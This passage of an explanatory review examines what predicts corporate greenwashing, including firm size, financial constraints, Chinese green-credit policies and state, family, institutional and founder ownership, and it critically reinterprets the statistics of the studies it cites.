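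| ESG score | Smallest firms | Second quarter | Third quarter | Largest firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Second quarter | 2 | 4 | 13 | 19 |
| Third quarter | 9 | 14 | 27 | 59 |
| Highest quarter | 7 | 24 | 77 | 138 |

Each cell covers about 366 company-years. The largest firms with the highest ESG scores therefore faced an accusation in about 38 percent of years, and the smallest firms with the lowest scores never did. Size matters within every row, but the effect of the ESG score is harder to read from the table because the size groups differ between rows. If high-scoring companies are generally bigger, the "largest firms" in the bottom row are bigger than those in the top row.

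As with other incident data, publicity may explain part of this pattern. Press coverage may depend on a company's reputation as well as its size. Marquis and Toffel cite a study of oil companies by Luo, Meier and Oberholzer-Gee (2012), in which spills attracted more coverage when the company had an especially good or especially bad CSR rating. A company with a high ESG score could therefore face more accusations than an average one for the same conduct.

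But fame alone does not explain which companies get accused. Telecommunications companies, many of them household names, were accused in only 1.5 percent of company-years, compared with 15.9 percent for utilities and 12.3 percent for energy companies. This fits Marquis and Toffel's distinction, since the public associates power stations and oil with pollution much more than it does telephone networks.

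Kathan and colleagues also tested whether a version of the Yu score identifies companies accused of greenwashing. The quarter of companies with the highest scores accounted for 98 of 391 cases, or 25 percent, as chance would produce. When they then sorted each score group by sales, the largest firms accounted for 282 cases, or 72 percent.

The gap score was no better at predicting accusations among the largest firms, which attract the most scrutiny. From the lowest gap group to the highest, these firms had 66, 65, 87 and 64 cases. This weakens the argument that the score detects greenwashing at obscure firms that nobody accuses. A researcher who measured greenwashing by accusations would conclude that size strongly predicts it, while one who used the gap score could reach a different conclusion from the same companies.

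### Analyst coverage

The number of financial analysts who follow a company can help separate scrutiny from size, because two companies with equal sales can have very different coverage. For this test, Kathan and colleagues built another gap measure, which subtracts a company's "real" performance from its "apparent" performance. Apparent performance is based on things the company says it is doing, such as setting emission targets and adopting water policies. Real performance is based on its emissions relative to revenue and on incidents recorded by RepRisk. They weighted each item by how well it predicted the severity of accusations, and standardised both totals before subtracting.

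In a regression on 4,583 company-years, this gap was smaller the following year at companies with more analysts and larger at companies with higher sales. The coefficient was −0.164 on the logarithm of the number of analysts and 0.118 on the logarithm of sales, so doubling the number of analysts goes with a gap about 0.11 smaller, and doubling sales with a gap about 0.08 larger. Both coefficients are only just significant at the 5 percent level.

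The association with analysts was much stronger among companies with high emissions relative to revenue (−0.432) than among those with low emissions (−0.008). This resembles Marquis, Toffel and Zhou's finding that scrutiny matters most for heavy polluters. The coefficient was also more negative for smaller companies (−0.137) than for larger ones (−0.061), but the standard errors are too large to show that the two groups differ.

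Among companies with below-median sales, a doubling of sales is associated with a gap about 0.17 smaller, while among those above the median it is associated with a gap about 0.36 larger. The overall size coefficient of 0.118 averages these opposite patterns and describes neither group well.

The increase among the largest companies may come partly from the measure. Kathan and colleagues counted RepRisk incidents without adjusting for company size, and a company with more factories and press coverage will usually have more recorded incidents, which lower its "real" performance and widen its gap. They also fitted the weights to accusations, so the public visibility of large firms affects the gap twice.

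The same bias makes the analyst result more credible. Analysts tend to follow prominent companies, so the bias should make gaps look wider where coverage is high, yet the researchers found narrower ones. The result still doesn't prove that analysts deter greenwashing, because analysts may prefer to follow companies that are already open with information. The regression has industry and year fixed effects but no company fixed effects, so it cannot rule this out.

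### Whether large firms greenwash more

None of these samples includes many small firms. The typical company in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* had annual sales of about $1.6 billion, and every company in the European sample belonged to a major share index. The studies compare very large companies with large ones, so their findings may not hold for a small private firm that publishes little and has no analysts following it.

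Among large listed companies, size predicts accusations of greenwashing, but the evidence does not establish that it predicts greenwashing itself, in either direction. Environmental damage is a better predictor than size of how selectively a company discloses. Companies that do more damage tend to disclose less selectively, although greenhouse gas reporting may account for some of that effect.

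## Profitability and financial constraints

Large, old companies can usually borrow more easily than small, young ones, so some of the apparent effect of size may be due to easier access to finance. A firm is financially constrained when it cannot pay for all its worthwhile projects because outside finance is unavailable or costs far more than its own cash. This is different from being unprofitable. A fast-growing company can make good profits and still need more than any bank will lend it, while a loss-making company with a rich parent company may borrow easily.

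### Why a shortage of money might encourage greenwashing

Cutting pollution usually means paying for equipment now, whereas claiming to be green costs very little. A firm short of cash is therefore less able to cut pollution, and it has more reason to pretend it has done so if lenders and investors favour green firms but cannot easily check their claims.

Suppose the equipment costs *I* and the firm pays an annual rate *r* to finance it. A green image is worth *B* a year in cheaper loans or easier share sales. As in Lyon and Maxwell's model, *αP* is the expected cost of exposure, here per year. Ignoring the small cost of a report, the firm gains *B* − *rI* by cleaning up and *B* − *αP* by pretending. It greenwashes when

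*αP* < *rI* and *αP* < *B*.

For example, suppose the equipment costs $20 million, the green image (*B*) is worth $2 million a year and the expected cost of exposure (*αP*) is $1.5 million a year. A firm that borrows at 5 percent cleans up because the equipment costs it $1 million a year in interest, while a firm that borrows at 15 percent would pay $3 million, so it greenwashes. Financial constraints may also raise *B*, because a firm that struggles to borrow gains more from impressing its bank. But they could raise *αP* too, if the firm would lose its only lender when exposed.

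There is good evidence that financially constrained firms do less to reduce their emissions. *Corporate Decarbonization under Financial Constraints* (Ng, Wang and Yu, 2023) found that constrained companies across 51 countries were less likely to cut their carbon emissions. The 2008 financial crisis provides a stronger test, because it forced some European banks to shrink their lending more than others. *Managerial and financial barriers during the green transition* reports that industrial plants cut their carbon emissions considerably less in areas served by banks that had to shrink their lending more.

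It is less clear that a green image brings in money. *Low-Carbon Transition Capacity* (2026) covers 13,168 firms from 2014 to 2024 and reports that those earning more of their revenue from environmentally beneficial activities were less financially constrained, especially if they had high emissions. But green revenue comes from real sales, so this result does not show that investors reward empty claims.

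Lenders may even charge companies more if they greenwash. In *Green Talk, Costly Walk*, Taddeo, Regoli and colleagues (2026) found that, among 411 large American companies from 2014 to 2023, those with higher greenwashing gap scores paid more for their debt. The link held for lasting differences between companies, and they conclude that lenders treat greenwashing as a persistent trait. However, the same correlation would appear if expensive debt led companies to greenwash, and their use of the previous year's score does little to rule this out.

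### How researchers measure constraint

Researchers cannot see which loans a bank would have refused, so they infer financial constraint from a company's accounts. A firm scores as more constrained on the Kaplan–Zingales index if it has little cash, low cash flow, low dividends and a lot of debt. Its score also rises if investors value it highly relative to its assets, which suggests it has good projects to fund. The Whited–Wu index combines cash flow, dividends, long-term debt and total assets with the sales growth of the firm and its industry. A slow-growing firm in a fast-growing industry gets a higher score, since a lack of money may be holding it back.

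The size–age index is simpler. Hadlock and Pierce (2010), in *New Evidence on Measuring Financial Constraints*, read what a sample of American companies had told investors about their ability to raise money. They then tested which characteristics predicted trouble, and proposed

index = −0.737*S* + 0.043*S*² − 0.040*A*

where *S* is the natural logarithm of total assets in millions of dollars, adjusted for inflation, and *A* is the number of years since the company's shares were first listed. A higher (less negative) score means more constraint. A company with $100 million in assets that listed 5 years ago scores −3.39 + 0.91 − 0.20 = −2.68. One with $2 billion that listed 30 years ago scores −5.60 + 2.48 − 1.20 = −4.32.

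An advantage of the index is that companies cannot easily manipulate their age. But it contains only size and age, so if it predicts greenwashing, the reason could be public visibility. It also treats every company with more than $4.5 billion in assets as if it had $4.5 billion, and every listing older than 37 years as if it were 37 years old. It therefore does little to distinguish among the very large companies that many greenwashing studies use.

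Many studies measure financial constraints by leverage, the ratio of debt to assets. This measure is ambiguous, because a company with a lot of debt may find it hard to borrow more, but lenders have evidently trusted it so far.

### Comparing constrained firms with others

Later papers often cite Zhang's *Are firms motivated to greenwash by financial constraints?* (2022) for the prediction that financially constrained firms greenwash more. Zhang compared disclosure and performance scores for firms around the world, and linked financial constraint to a wider gap between the two. A wider gap does not show that constrained firms make more environmental claims, because it could come entirely from lower spending on cutting pollution.

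Xia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Financial constraints and corporate greenwashing strategies in China*, measured greenwashing by checking whether listed Chinese companies had reported their official environmental penalties, rather than by using ratings. In 2017 and 2018 the companies disclosed only 13.6 percent of these penalties. Companies with more debt were more likely to greenwash, and the researchers attribute the omissions mainly to companies' future need for investment and finance.

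With only two years of data, the researchers were mostly comparing different companies, and indebted companies may differ in other ways, such as having weaker managers. They might also report less about everything, because a thorough environmental report takes staff and money to prepare. A company short of both may leave out its fines along with its water use and recycling.

This kind of general silence has the opposite effect on a gap score. If a constrained firm closes its sustainability department, its disclosure score may fall further than its performance rating, which would make the firm look less like a greenwasher.

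### China's green credit rule

In its 2012 Green Credit Guidelines, China's banking regulator told banks to sort customers by environmental risk and refuse credit to risky ones that did not reduce it. The rule made borrowing harder for some industries but not others, so researchers can use a method called difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups changed.

*Corporate Greenwashing Unexpectedly Caused by the Green Credit Policy* (2024) uses 35,885 yearly observations of listed Chinese companies from 2008 to 2023. The researchers measured greenwashing by counting how many of seven favourable items each company reported, such as environmental awards and staff training, and dividing the count by the logarithm of its environmental investment plus one. They also measured each company's dependence on outside finance, as the share of its capital spending that its operating cash flow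 did not cover, because the policy should matter most to companies that need to borrow.

Greenwashing rose after 2012 in the restricted industries, and rose more at companies that depended more on outside finance. The trends had been similar before the rule. The effect was weaker at state-owned companies, which banks may treat more leniently, and at companies that could get credit from their suppliers and customers. These results fit the idea that companies greenwash to regain access to loans.

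The size of the effect is not credible, though. The coefficient is 2.131 for each unit of exposure to the rule, and average exposure was 1.88, so the rule would have raised the average score by about 4.0. But the average score was only 2.47, and scores cannot be negative. The exposure figures are also odd. A value above 1 normally means that a company's operations are losing cash, and the median was 1.98, so more than half of these listed companies would have been losing cash from their operations.

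The estimates for bank credit do not match the headline result either. Each unit of exposure reduced the credit measure by 0.081, and each unit of credit was associated with a 0.502 lower greenwashing score, so the effect through bank credit is 0.041 (the product of the two). The rest of the effect in that regression was 0.193, so the total should be about 0.23, a ninth of the headline figure. The loss of credit accounts for less than a fifth of even that smaller total.

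The way the score is calculated also makes this result more likely. Companies that lose loans have less to invest in the environment, so their scores rise even if they report the same items as before. Other research suggests that these companies did cut back on such investment. Zheng, Lan and colleagues' *Green Credit Guidelines and financial resilience* studied 491 listed companies from 2009 to 2018 and found that the rule reduced green innovation at heavy polluters, particularly private, smaller, financially constrained and less profitable ones.

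### Cheaper green loans

If scarce credit encourages greenwashing, cheaper credit should reduce it. From 2017, Chinese local governments began to pay some or all of the interest on certified green loans. In *Does Fiscal and Financial Green Policy Coordination Curb Corporate "Greenwashing"?*, Fang and Liu (2025) compared companies before and after their home cities adopted such a subsidy. They used 12,588 yearly observations from 2011 to 2022 and a separate baseline for each company. The gap score fell by 0.088, or 0.077 standard deviations.

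Fang and Liu then divided the companies using the Whited–Wu index. The score fell by 0.192 at the more constrained companies and by 0.059 at the others, where the change was not statistically significant. They report that the difference between the groups is significant, but the standard errors of the two estimates suggest it is only about 1.5 times its own standard error. They also say they split the companies at the median, yet one group has 2,442 observations and the other 9,514.

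Cheaper loans may not be the main reason for the fall in gap scores. The subsidy raised a company's chance of getting a green loan by only 3.1 percentage points. For these extra borrowers to account for the whole effect, their scores would have had to fall by an average of about 2.8, or 2.4 standard deviations, which is very unlikely. The subsidy also required independent certification of the project, and companies with high gap scores before the policy became less likely to get green loans. Some companies may have improved their conduct or toned down their claims to qualify, in which case stricter checking would explain more of the fall than cheaper loans do.

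Such findings can be fragile, as studies of another Chinese policy contradict each other. In June 2017 the government created the first pilot zones for green finance. *Green finance reform policy increases corporate hypocritical business strategies* (2024) compares companies' ESG disclosures with their performance and reports that the zones increased greenwashing. *Do pilot zones for green finance reform and innovation avoid ESG greenwashing* covers 1,200 listed companies from 2011 to 2021 and reports that the zones reduced it, especially at companies with severe financial constraints. Fang and Liu included the zones as a control variable and also found a reduction.

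### Profitability

Profitable firms can pay for pollution cuts with their own cash, so they should greenwash less if a lack of money drives greenwashing. But they can also afford sustainability staff, consultants and glossy reports, which may raise their disclosure scores faster than their environmental performance.

Three of the Chinese studies can be compared directly, and all three control for return on assets (profit divided by total assets). *Peeking into Corporate Greenwashing through the Readability of ESG Disclosures* is one of them, though it is mainly about how hard the reports are to read. The table converts the studies' coefficients to a common scale, showing how many standard deviations the greenwashing score changes when profitability or debt is one standard deviation higher.

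| Study | Yearly observations | Return on assets | Debt relative to assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corporate Greenwashing Unexpectedly Caused by the Green Credit Policy* | 35,885 | +0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Fang and Liu | 12,588 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| *Peeking into Corporate Greenwashing through the Readability of ESG Disclosures* | 3,403 | −0.02 (not significant) | Not included |

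These effects are all tiny. Even the two significant ones are too small to help anyone identify a greenwasher.

Some researchers study the reverse question, whether greenwashing affects profits. The asset manager Mirova summarises a study of 349 listed Chinese companies from 2017 to 2020, which found that companies with higher gap scores had a lower return on assets. The researchers attribute this to the cost of covering up false claims, though the low profits could equally have come first. *Deciphering the Intricate Influence of Greenwashing and Environmental Performance on Financial Outcome* (Sidney and Liao, 2025) reports no significant direct effect of greenwashing on financial performance among 312 Chinese companies from 2009 to 2022.

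Financial constraints predict greenwashing more consistently than low profits do. Most of the studies that measure constraints, or a change in access to credit, link scarcer money to more greenwashing, though their estimates are often weak. If a general shortage of money were the cause, low profits should also predict greenwashing, but they barely do. In Fang and Liu's data, companies with higher profits, more cash from operations or more debt had slightly higher greenwashing scores. The debt result fits the theory that financial constraints lead to greenwashing, but the profit and cash results contradict it.

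## State, family and institutional ownership

A company's access to finance depends partly on who owns it. A state bank may lend to a state-owned firm that a commercial lender would turn away, while a family may refuse to sell new shares because that would dilute its control. Owners also elect directors, so they influence how closely anyone checks managers' claims.

*Family-Controlled Firms and Environmental Sustainability* (Dyck, Lins and colleagues, 2024) traces the ultimate owners of 3,832 listed companies in 35 countries, excluding the United States, Russia and China. In 2022, families controlled 39 percent of the companies, governments controlled 7 percent, and 45 percent had no controlling shareholder. Institutional investors, such as pension funds and asset managers, rarely control a company, but together they often own most of its shares.

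### State ownership

A government can tell a company it owns to cut pollution even if the investment will never pay for itself, and state-owned companies can often borrow cheaply. Both should favour real action over empty claims. But officials may be reluctant to punish a company that belongs to the state. Its managers also have reason to appear to meet official goals, because officials can decide their careers.

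Weak penalties can cancel the benefit of cheap credit. In the earlier example of the $20 million equipment, a firm with a 5 percent loan cleaned up because the interest was $1 million a year, less than the $1.5 million it could expect to lose by pretending. If the same firm were state-owned and lenient regulators halved that expected loss to $750,000, pretending would cost less than cleaning up.

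Research on this question has concentrated on China, where corporate social responsibility (CSR) reporting spread quickly. The Chinese consultancy Syntao counted one CSR report in 2006, from the state-owned electricity company State Grid, and reports from 1,722 companies in 2012, according to Dialogue Earth's *Environmental reporting in China still likely to be greenwash*.

In *Corporate Social Responsibility Reporting in China*, Marquis and Qian (2014) argue that companies publish social responsibility reports in response to government signals about how they should behave. They studied about 1,600 listed companies from 2006 to 2009, and examined whether a company published a report separately from whether real activity lay behind it. In their account, a company's dependence on the government affects whether it reports at all. This dependence differs by ownership, since a state firm answers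 to the government as its owner, while a private firm may need official goodwill that it cannot take for granted.

Whether a company's report is symbolic depends more on the risk that officials will check it than on who owns the company. Marquis and Qian found that companies were more likely to back their reports with action where government monitoring was more likely, such as in regions with better-developed government institutions. A closely supervised state-owned company could therefore publish a more honest report than a private company in a province with little monitoring, while elsewhere the private company's report could be more honest.

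*Environmental social and governance reporting in China* (2013) links ownership and membership of certain stock exchanges to how often companies disclose ESG information. It concludes that reporting influences later environmental performance, which would mean the reporting is not purely symbolic. However, companies with good environmental records may simply be more willing to publish them.

If state ownership mainly adds pressure to display compliance, its apparent effect will depend on the greenwashing measure. For example, the Chinese company that scored 55 on Huang and Huang's checklist covered 12 of the 20 items, 9 of them vaguely. If its state owner told it to follow the official guidelines more fully and it added four items, three of them vague, its omission score would fall from 40 to 20 and its vagueness score would stay at 75. Its greenwashing score would fall to √(20 × 75), or 39.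 Under a gap score, the same additions could make the company look like a worse greenwasher by raising its disclosure rating.

Later Chinese studies often compare how state and private firms react to a policy. The two studies of the 2012 green credit rule, for example, found that state-owned companies reacted less, in greenwashing and in green innovation. But neither shows that state firms greenwash less overall. If a policy raised the average greenwashing score from 2.0 to 2.6 at private firms and from 3.0 to 3.2 at state firms, the state firms would have reacted less but would still greenwash more.

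Companies rarely move between state and private ownership, so a regression with a separate baseline for each company has very few ownership changes from which to estimate an effect on greenwashing. Without those baselines, differences in average greenwashing between state-owned and private companies may instead reflect size, age or a concentration in heavy industry.

### Why Chinese results may not apply elsewhere

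In China, the government owns and regulates state firms and often lends to them through state banks. A state firm that pleases officials may therefore benefit in all three relationships. Elsewhere these roles are usually more separate. The Norwegian state, for example, owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, but the company also faces independent courts, a free press and foreign shareholders. Campaigners in Norway can expose a misleading claim whether or not officials want them to, so state ownership is less likely to reduce the expected damage from exposure.

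Private ownership may also mean something different in China. Dyck and colleagues excluded Chinese companies from their sample because families find it hard to establish effective control there. If private owners in China also depend heavily on official approval, state and private firms may differ less there than in countries where private owners are more independent.

The available samples make it hard to check these possibilities. Governments controlled only about 270 of the 3,832 companies in the 35-country sample, or fewer than eight per country on average. Pooling them across countries would average over governments that treat their companies very differently.

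### Family ownership

A family that controls a company may care about more than profit. Its name may be on the products, it may live near the factory, and it may want its grandchildren to inherit a respected business. Researchers call the non-financial value a family gets from its company socioemotional wealth. A family that fears losing it should avoid both polluting and making false claims about pollution.

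*Family firms and environmental performance*, a review of research from 2009 to 2020, describes the opposing argument that families can use their power over a listed company to take private benefits at other shareholders' expense. They may appoint unqualified relatives or keep poor managers in place, which leaves less money and skill for environmental work. Outside shareholders can do little about this if the family has most of the votes. Founders' voting control creates a similar problem even without a family dynasty.

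In an early study, Berrone and colleagues (2010) compared 194 American companies that had to report their toxic emissions by law between 1998 and 2002. Family-controlled companies performed better environmentally than the others, particularly at the local level, as one would expect if families care what their neighbours think. The emissions data are a strength because a company could not improve its result just by writing a better sustainability report.

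The wider literature is less favourable to family firms. *Family firms and environmental performance* combined earlier studies covering 40,910 firms and found that family involvement is associated, on average, with slightly worse environmental performance. The association was more negative in studies that counted a company as a family firm only if the family both owned and managed it, which fits the argument about weak outside checks.

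The association with family ownership was also more negative in studies that measured operational practices, such as preventing pollution or managing suppliers, than in studies that measured environmental communication. The review had predicted this difference on the grounds that families concerned about their reputation would be better at green marketing than at green operations. If that is right, family firms greenwash more than other firms. But the comparison is across different studies, which may cover different countries and kinds of company, so it does not show that the same families do better at environmental communication than at operations.

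Dyck and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern. They argue that a family with most of its wealth in one company will manage any environmental risk that could destroy the company but neglect minor environmental matters. The family also has little reason to produce detailed reports, since its members already know what the company is doing. They give the example of Warren Buffett, the controlling shareholder of the American conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway, who told its 2019 annual meeting that the company measured up well on ESG matters but kept needless reporting to a minimum.

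To test this, they compared two measures from Refinitiv, the successor to the Asset4 ratings. One was the company's reported carbon emissions from its own operations and the energy it bought. The other was a count of 73 yes-or-no items, most of which record whether the company has an environmental policy or target, such as a policy on water efficiency.

| Measure | Family-controlled firms compared with firms that have no controlling shareholder |
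|---|---|
| Whether the firm reports its carbon emissions | No detectable difference |
| Level of carbon emissions | No detectable difference |
| Level of carbon emissions in countries with weak climate policy | About 20 percent lower |
| Count of environmental policies and targets | Significantly lower |

Dyck and colleagues interpret family firms' lower emissions in countries with weak climate policy as preparation for stricter rules. The regressions control for industry, country and firm characteristics, but they use data from a single year, so they cannot show whether families cut emissions or already owned cleaner businesses. A quarter of the companies did not report their emissions, although family firms were no more likely than others to be among them.

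These results help explain why other studies found family firms to be worse for the environment. Dyck and colleagues estimate that carbon emissions have a weight of only 2 to 10 percent in the environmental scores of two major raters, Refinitiv and Sustainalytics. In their sample, a simple count of policies and targets accounts for about 77 percent of the variation in Refinitiv's environmental score (a correlation of 0.88). Refinitiv also gives a zero to companies that don't mention a policy, whether or not they have one.

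This is also a problem for gap scores. A family firm that emits no more carbon than its competitors but publishes fewer policies may lose more on its performance rating than on its disclosure rating. It would then look more like a greenwasher than they do, even though it claims less.

Kim, Fairclough and Dibrell (2017) avoided subtracting one rating from another in *Attention, Action, and Greenwash in Family-Influenced Firms*. They asked whether managers who wrote more about the environment also did more about it. Their evidence came from the letters to shareholders of 97 firms in five polluting industries and from KLD, a database that rates companies' social and environmental conduct. A regression for this purpose has the form

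action = *a* + *b* × attention + *c* × family + *d* × (attention × family) + error

where *family* is 1 for a family-influenced firm and 0 for any other. The link between words and action is *b* at other firms and *b* + *d* at family firms. If *b* were 0.1 and *d* were 0.3, the same increase in attention would go with four times as much extra action at a family firm.

Kim and colleagues found that *d* was positive, so environmental statements predicted action better at family firms than at other firms. But this method can miss exaggeration when all firms exaggerate to the same degree. If every family firm claimed to do twice what it did, the firms that claimed the most would still be the ones that did the most, and the regression would find a strong link. With only 97 firms, a few unusual companies could also change the estimate considerably.

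On balance, studies that look at emissions or compare what firms say with what they do give little reason to think that family firms greenwash more than others. The evidence that they greenwash more relies more on averages across very different studies. It is harder to judge whether a family firm that stays silent is being modest or hiding something, because outsiders cannot check unpublished records.

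### Institutional investors

Pension funds and asset managers have the staff to compare a company's reports with its record, and enough votes to influence directors. They may also want accurate ESG information for their investment decisions. But a fund that investigates a company bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with every other shareholder, so each fund has a reason to leave the work to others.

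Institutional investors' money can also encourage greenwashing. Yu and colleagues mention Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund, then worth €1.17 trillion, which had begun investing through share indices that select companies on ESG grounds. When a good ESG rating attracts such investment, a company gains more from a green image, even an undeserved one.

In their sample of large companies, Yu and colleagues found less greenwashing where institutional investors owned more of the shares. The regression coefficient is −0.366, with ownership measured as a share from 0 to 1, so one percentage point more institutional ownership goes with a greenwashing score 0.0037 lower. Yu and colleagues misread the coefficient as a percentage when they write that a 1 percent increase in institutional ownership reduces greenwashing by 0.36 percent.

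Changes in this score are easier to interpret in standard deviations than in percentages, which have no fixed meaning because the score can be zero or negative. A fall of 0.0037 is a decrease of about 0.3 percent for a company with a score of 1.35, but about 9 percent for one at 0.039, the sample average before the sector adjustment. For a company at zero, the percentage is undefined. For one at −0.5, which already counts as modest, the same fall to −0.5037 would be calculated as a percentage increase.

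| Difference between companies | Difference in greenwashing score | In standard deviations of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point more institutional ownership | −0.0037 | −0.005 |
| 10 percentage points more | −0.037 | −0.05 |
| 29 percentage points more (one standard deviation) | −0.107 | −0.14 |
| Shares also listed on a foreign stock exchange | −0.144 | −0.18 |

The effect of institutional ownership is statistically clear but modest. The coefficient is nine times its standard error, and it stayed between −0.31 and −0.45 across 24 versions of the regression. The versions differed mostly in how they measured profitability, liquidity and national development, so they do little to test whether the investors caused the difference in greenwashing.

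Other characteristics explain much of the correlation between institutional ownership and the greenwashing score, which is −0.31 before any controls, compared with an estimate of −0.14 after them. Companies with more institutional ownership also tend to have more independent directors (correlation 0.49) and to come from richer countries (0.29). Controlling for similar differences that the regression omits could bring the estimate closer to zero.

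Institutional investors may also lower the gap score by pressing for board reforms that raise the governance part of the performance rating. Under the earlier assumptions about that part's weight and spread, a 5-point rise out of 100 would be enough to lower the gap score by 0.107, without any change in the company's environmental claims or pollution.

Investors could also lower a company's greenwashing score by getting it to disclose less, which would narrow the gap between its disclosure and its performance. Yu and colleagues cite research suggesting that some shareholders discourage environmental disclosure because they expect green practices to raise costs and hurt the share price. To distinguish this from effective monitoring, researchers would need to estimate the effects of institutional ownership on disclosure and on performance separately.

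*Institutional Investors and ESG Preferences*, which covers American companies and institutional portfolios from 2010 to 2019, casts doubt on whether investors are committed monitors. Investors tended to add companies with high ESG scores to their portfolios, but they were less likely to hold large stakes in companies with higher scores and gave those companies smaller portfolio weights. A fund could use many such small holdings to make its portfolio look green, while having little reason to investigate each company.

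That result also shows that investors choose companies partly for characteristics related to their ESG scores, so ownership may respond to ratings as well as influence them. A better test would use changes in ownership that are unrelated to a company's conduct. For example, when a share index changes its membership rules, funds that track it have to buy shares in some companies and sell those in others, regardless of the companies' environmental records.

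### Listing on a foreign stock exchange

A company that lists its shares abroad must satisfy a second set of regulators and attracts investors from another country. Yu and colleagues found that such cross-listed companies had greenwashing scores 0.144 lower than companies listed only at home. This is about the difference associated with 39 percentage points more institutional ownership.

The estimate for cross-listing depends heavily on what else the regression includes. It is −0.286 when cross-listing is the only characteristic included, −0.144 with the main controls, and −0.092 when the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, replaces national income. About three-quarters of the companies were cross-listed in at least one year, so the comparison relies on a minority of large companies that were listed only in their home country, and these may differ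 in ways the controls miss.

The finding on foreign listings is more credible than the one on institutional ownership because a different measure supports it. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou also found less selective disclosure among companies listed abroad, by about 0.12 standard deviations, and their score does not depend on a rater's view of governance. But both studies mainly compare different companies with each other, so the difference may arise because companies with little to hide are more willing to accept a foreign regulator.

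## Founder control and dual-class shares

Shareholders can discipline a company's managers only if they can outvote them. In many companies they cannot, because the company has dual-class shares. The public buys shares that usually carry one vote each, while founders or other insiders keep a second class that carries more. Google's founders, for example, hold shares with ten votes each, as Nüesch notes in *Dual-class shares, external financing needs, and firm performance*.

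Dual-class shares have become common in the United States. According to *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (2019), a working paper since updated, more than 40 percent of the companies that went public in 2025 had them. Dual-class companies made up over 9 percent of the US stock market's value from 2013 to 2022, up from just over 2 percent in the early 1980s.

### Votes and economic stake

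Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 10 of them, with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 90, with one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6 percent, and can win any ordinary shareholder vote alone. But she receives only 10 percent of the dividends and bears only 10 percent of any fall in the company's value. The wedge is the difference between her share of the votes and her share of the equity, here 42.6 percentage points.

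More generally, if a founder owns a fraction *e* of the equity in shares with *k* votes each, and all other shares have one vote, then

founder's share of votes = *ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*)

The founder holds more than half the votes whenever *e* is greater than 1 / (*k* + 1). With ten-vote shares, a founder therefore needs about 9.1 percent of the equity to control the company.

Founders use dual-class shares to raise money without losing control. A founder with 60 of a company's 100 ordinary shares loses her majority once the company sells 20 new ones to other people. If her shares have ten votes each and all others have one, the company can sell almost 560 new shares before that happens.

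Some researchers divide the founder's share of votes by her share of equity instead of subtracting one from the other. The two measures can rank companies very differently, as this table for ten-vote shares shows.

| Founder's share of equity | Share of votes | Wedge (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.9% | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 52.6% | 42.6 | 5.3 |
| 24% | 75.9% | 51.9 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 40.9 | 1.8 |

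The ratio is highest for the founder with 2 percent of the equity, although the other shareholders can easily outvote her.

### What managers do with extra votes

Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, used data from 1995 to 2003 to study how American companies behave when insiders have a larger share of the votes than of the equity. In their largest sample, directors and executives together held an average of 67 percent of the votes and 39 percent of the equity, and the ratio of votes to equity averaged 2.2. They report results using this ratio, and say that using the difference between the two shares gave very similar results.

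| Decision | Sample | Difference when the ratio is one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Holding cash | 503 companies | An extra dollar of cash is worth $0.08 less to shareholders |
| Chief executive's pay | 150 companies | $1.05 million a year more |
| Buying other companies | 410 acquisitions | Return on the buyer's shares around the announcement is 1.04 points lower |
| Large increases in capital spending | 427 companies | An extra dollar of spending adds $0.27 less to shareholder value |

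The pay difference is large relative to the average chief executive's pay in the sample, which was $3.54 million. The result for cash is weaker, significant only at the 10 percent level. All four effects were larger at companies where insiders held at least half the votes, which suggests that the ratio matters most when insiders have control.

The researchers also examined whether companies withdrew from planned acquisitions that investors disliked. Among the quarter of deals with the worst share-price reactions, the predicted chance of withdrawal was 9.3 percent where the ratio was low and 0.6 percent where it was high. This is their most relevant result for greenwashing because it concerns whether managers change course when outsiders object. However, only 24 of the 434 deals in this part of the study were withdrawn.

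Managers who plan to enrich themselves might first arrange to have more votes and less equity, which would reverse the direction of cause. Masulis and his co-authors consider this unlikely because the ratio of votes to equity barely changes from year to year. But this stability means that they were mostly comparing different companies rather than the same company over time. They controlled for past profitability, in case bad managers both seek more votes and make worse decisions, and they accept that another unmeasured difference could still explain the results.

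### Why founder control could work either way

None of those decisions concerned the environment, and a founder who can ignore shareholders could choose to pollute less. *Control Rights and Corporate Sustainability Around the World* (Dyck, Lins and colleagues, 2018) takes its predictions from a theory by the economists Bénabou and Tirole. Environmental investment usually costs money now and pays off later, if at all. Insiders will invest more than outside shareholders want if they are patient and get enough personal satisfaction from the result, for example from earning their community's respect. If insiders are impatient, or care less about the environment than outsiders do, giving outsiders more power should improve the company's environmental performance.

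A founder with a smaller economic stake bears less of the cost of either kind of behaviour. Suppose cutting emissions costs a company $1 million and brings no financial return. A founder with 10 percent of the equity bears $100,000 of the cost, so she will approve the project if she personally values the result at $150,000. If she held 20 percent, she would bear $200,000 and reject it.

The same reasoning applies to greenwashing. As before, let *B* be the value of a green image to the company and *αP* the expected cost of exposure. Let *F* be the value that the founder personally places on appearing green, whether in fame, invitations or political influence. Compared with saying nothing, greenwashing benefits her when

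*F* > *e*(*αP* − *B*)

If *B* is $1 million and *αP* is $1.5 million, greenwashing costs the company $500,000 on average. A founder with 60 percent of the equity loses $300,000 of this, but a founder with 10 percent loses only $50,000, so she needs much less personal benefit to go ahead. If the figures were reversed, greenwashing would earn the company $500,000 on average, and an honest founder with 10 percent would give up only $50,000 by refusing. If both founders have control, the one with the smaller stake loses less money by following her own preferences, whether she is vain and wants to greenwash or honest and wants to refuse.

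Dyck and his co-authors studied 3,487 companies in 41 countries outside the United States from 2004 to 2015 and found some evidence that the preferences of those in control affect a company's environmental score. Family-controlled companies had lower scores mainly in countries where people place less value on protecting the environment, and there was no such difference in continental Europe, where people value it highly.

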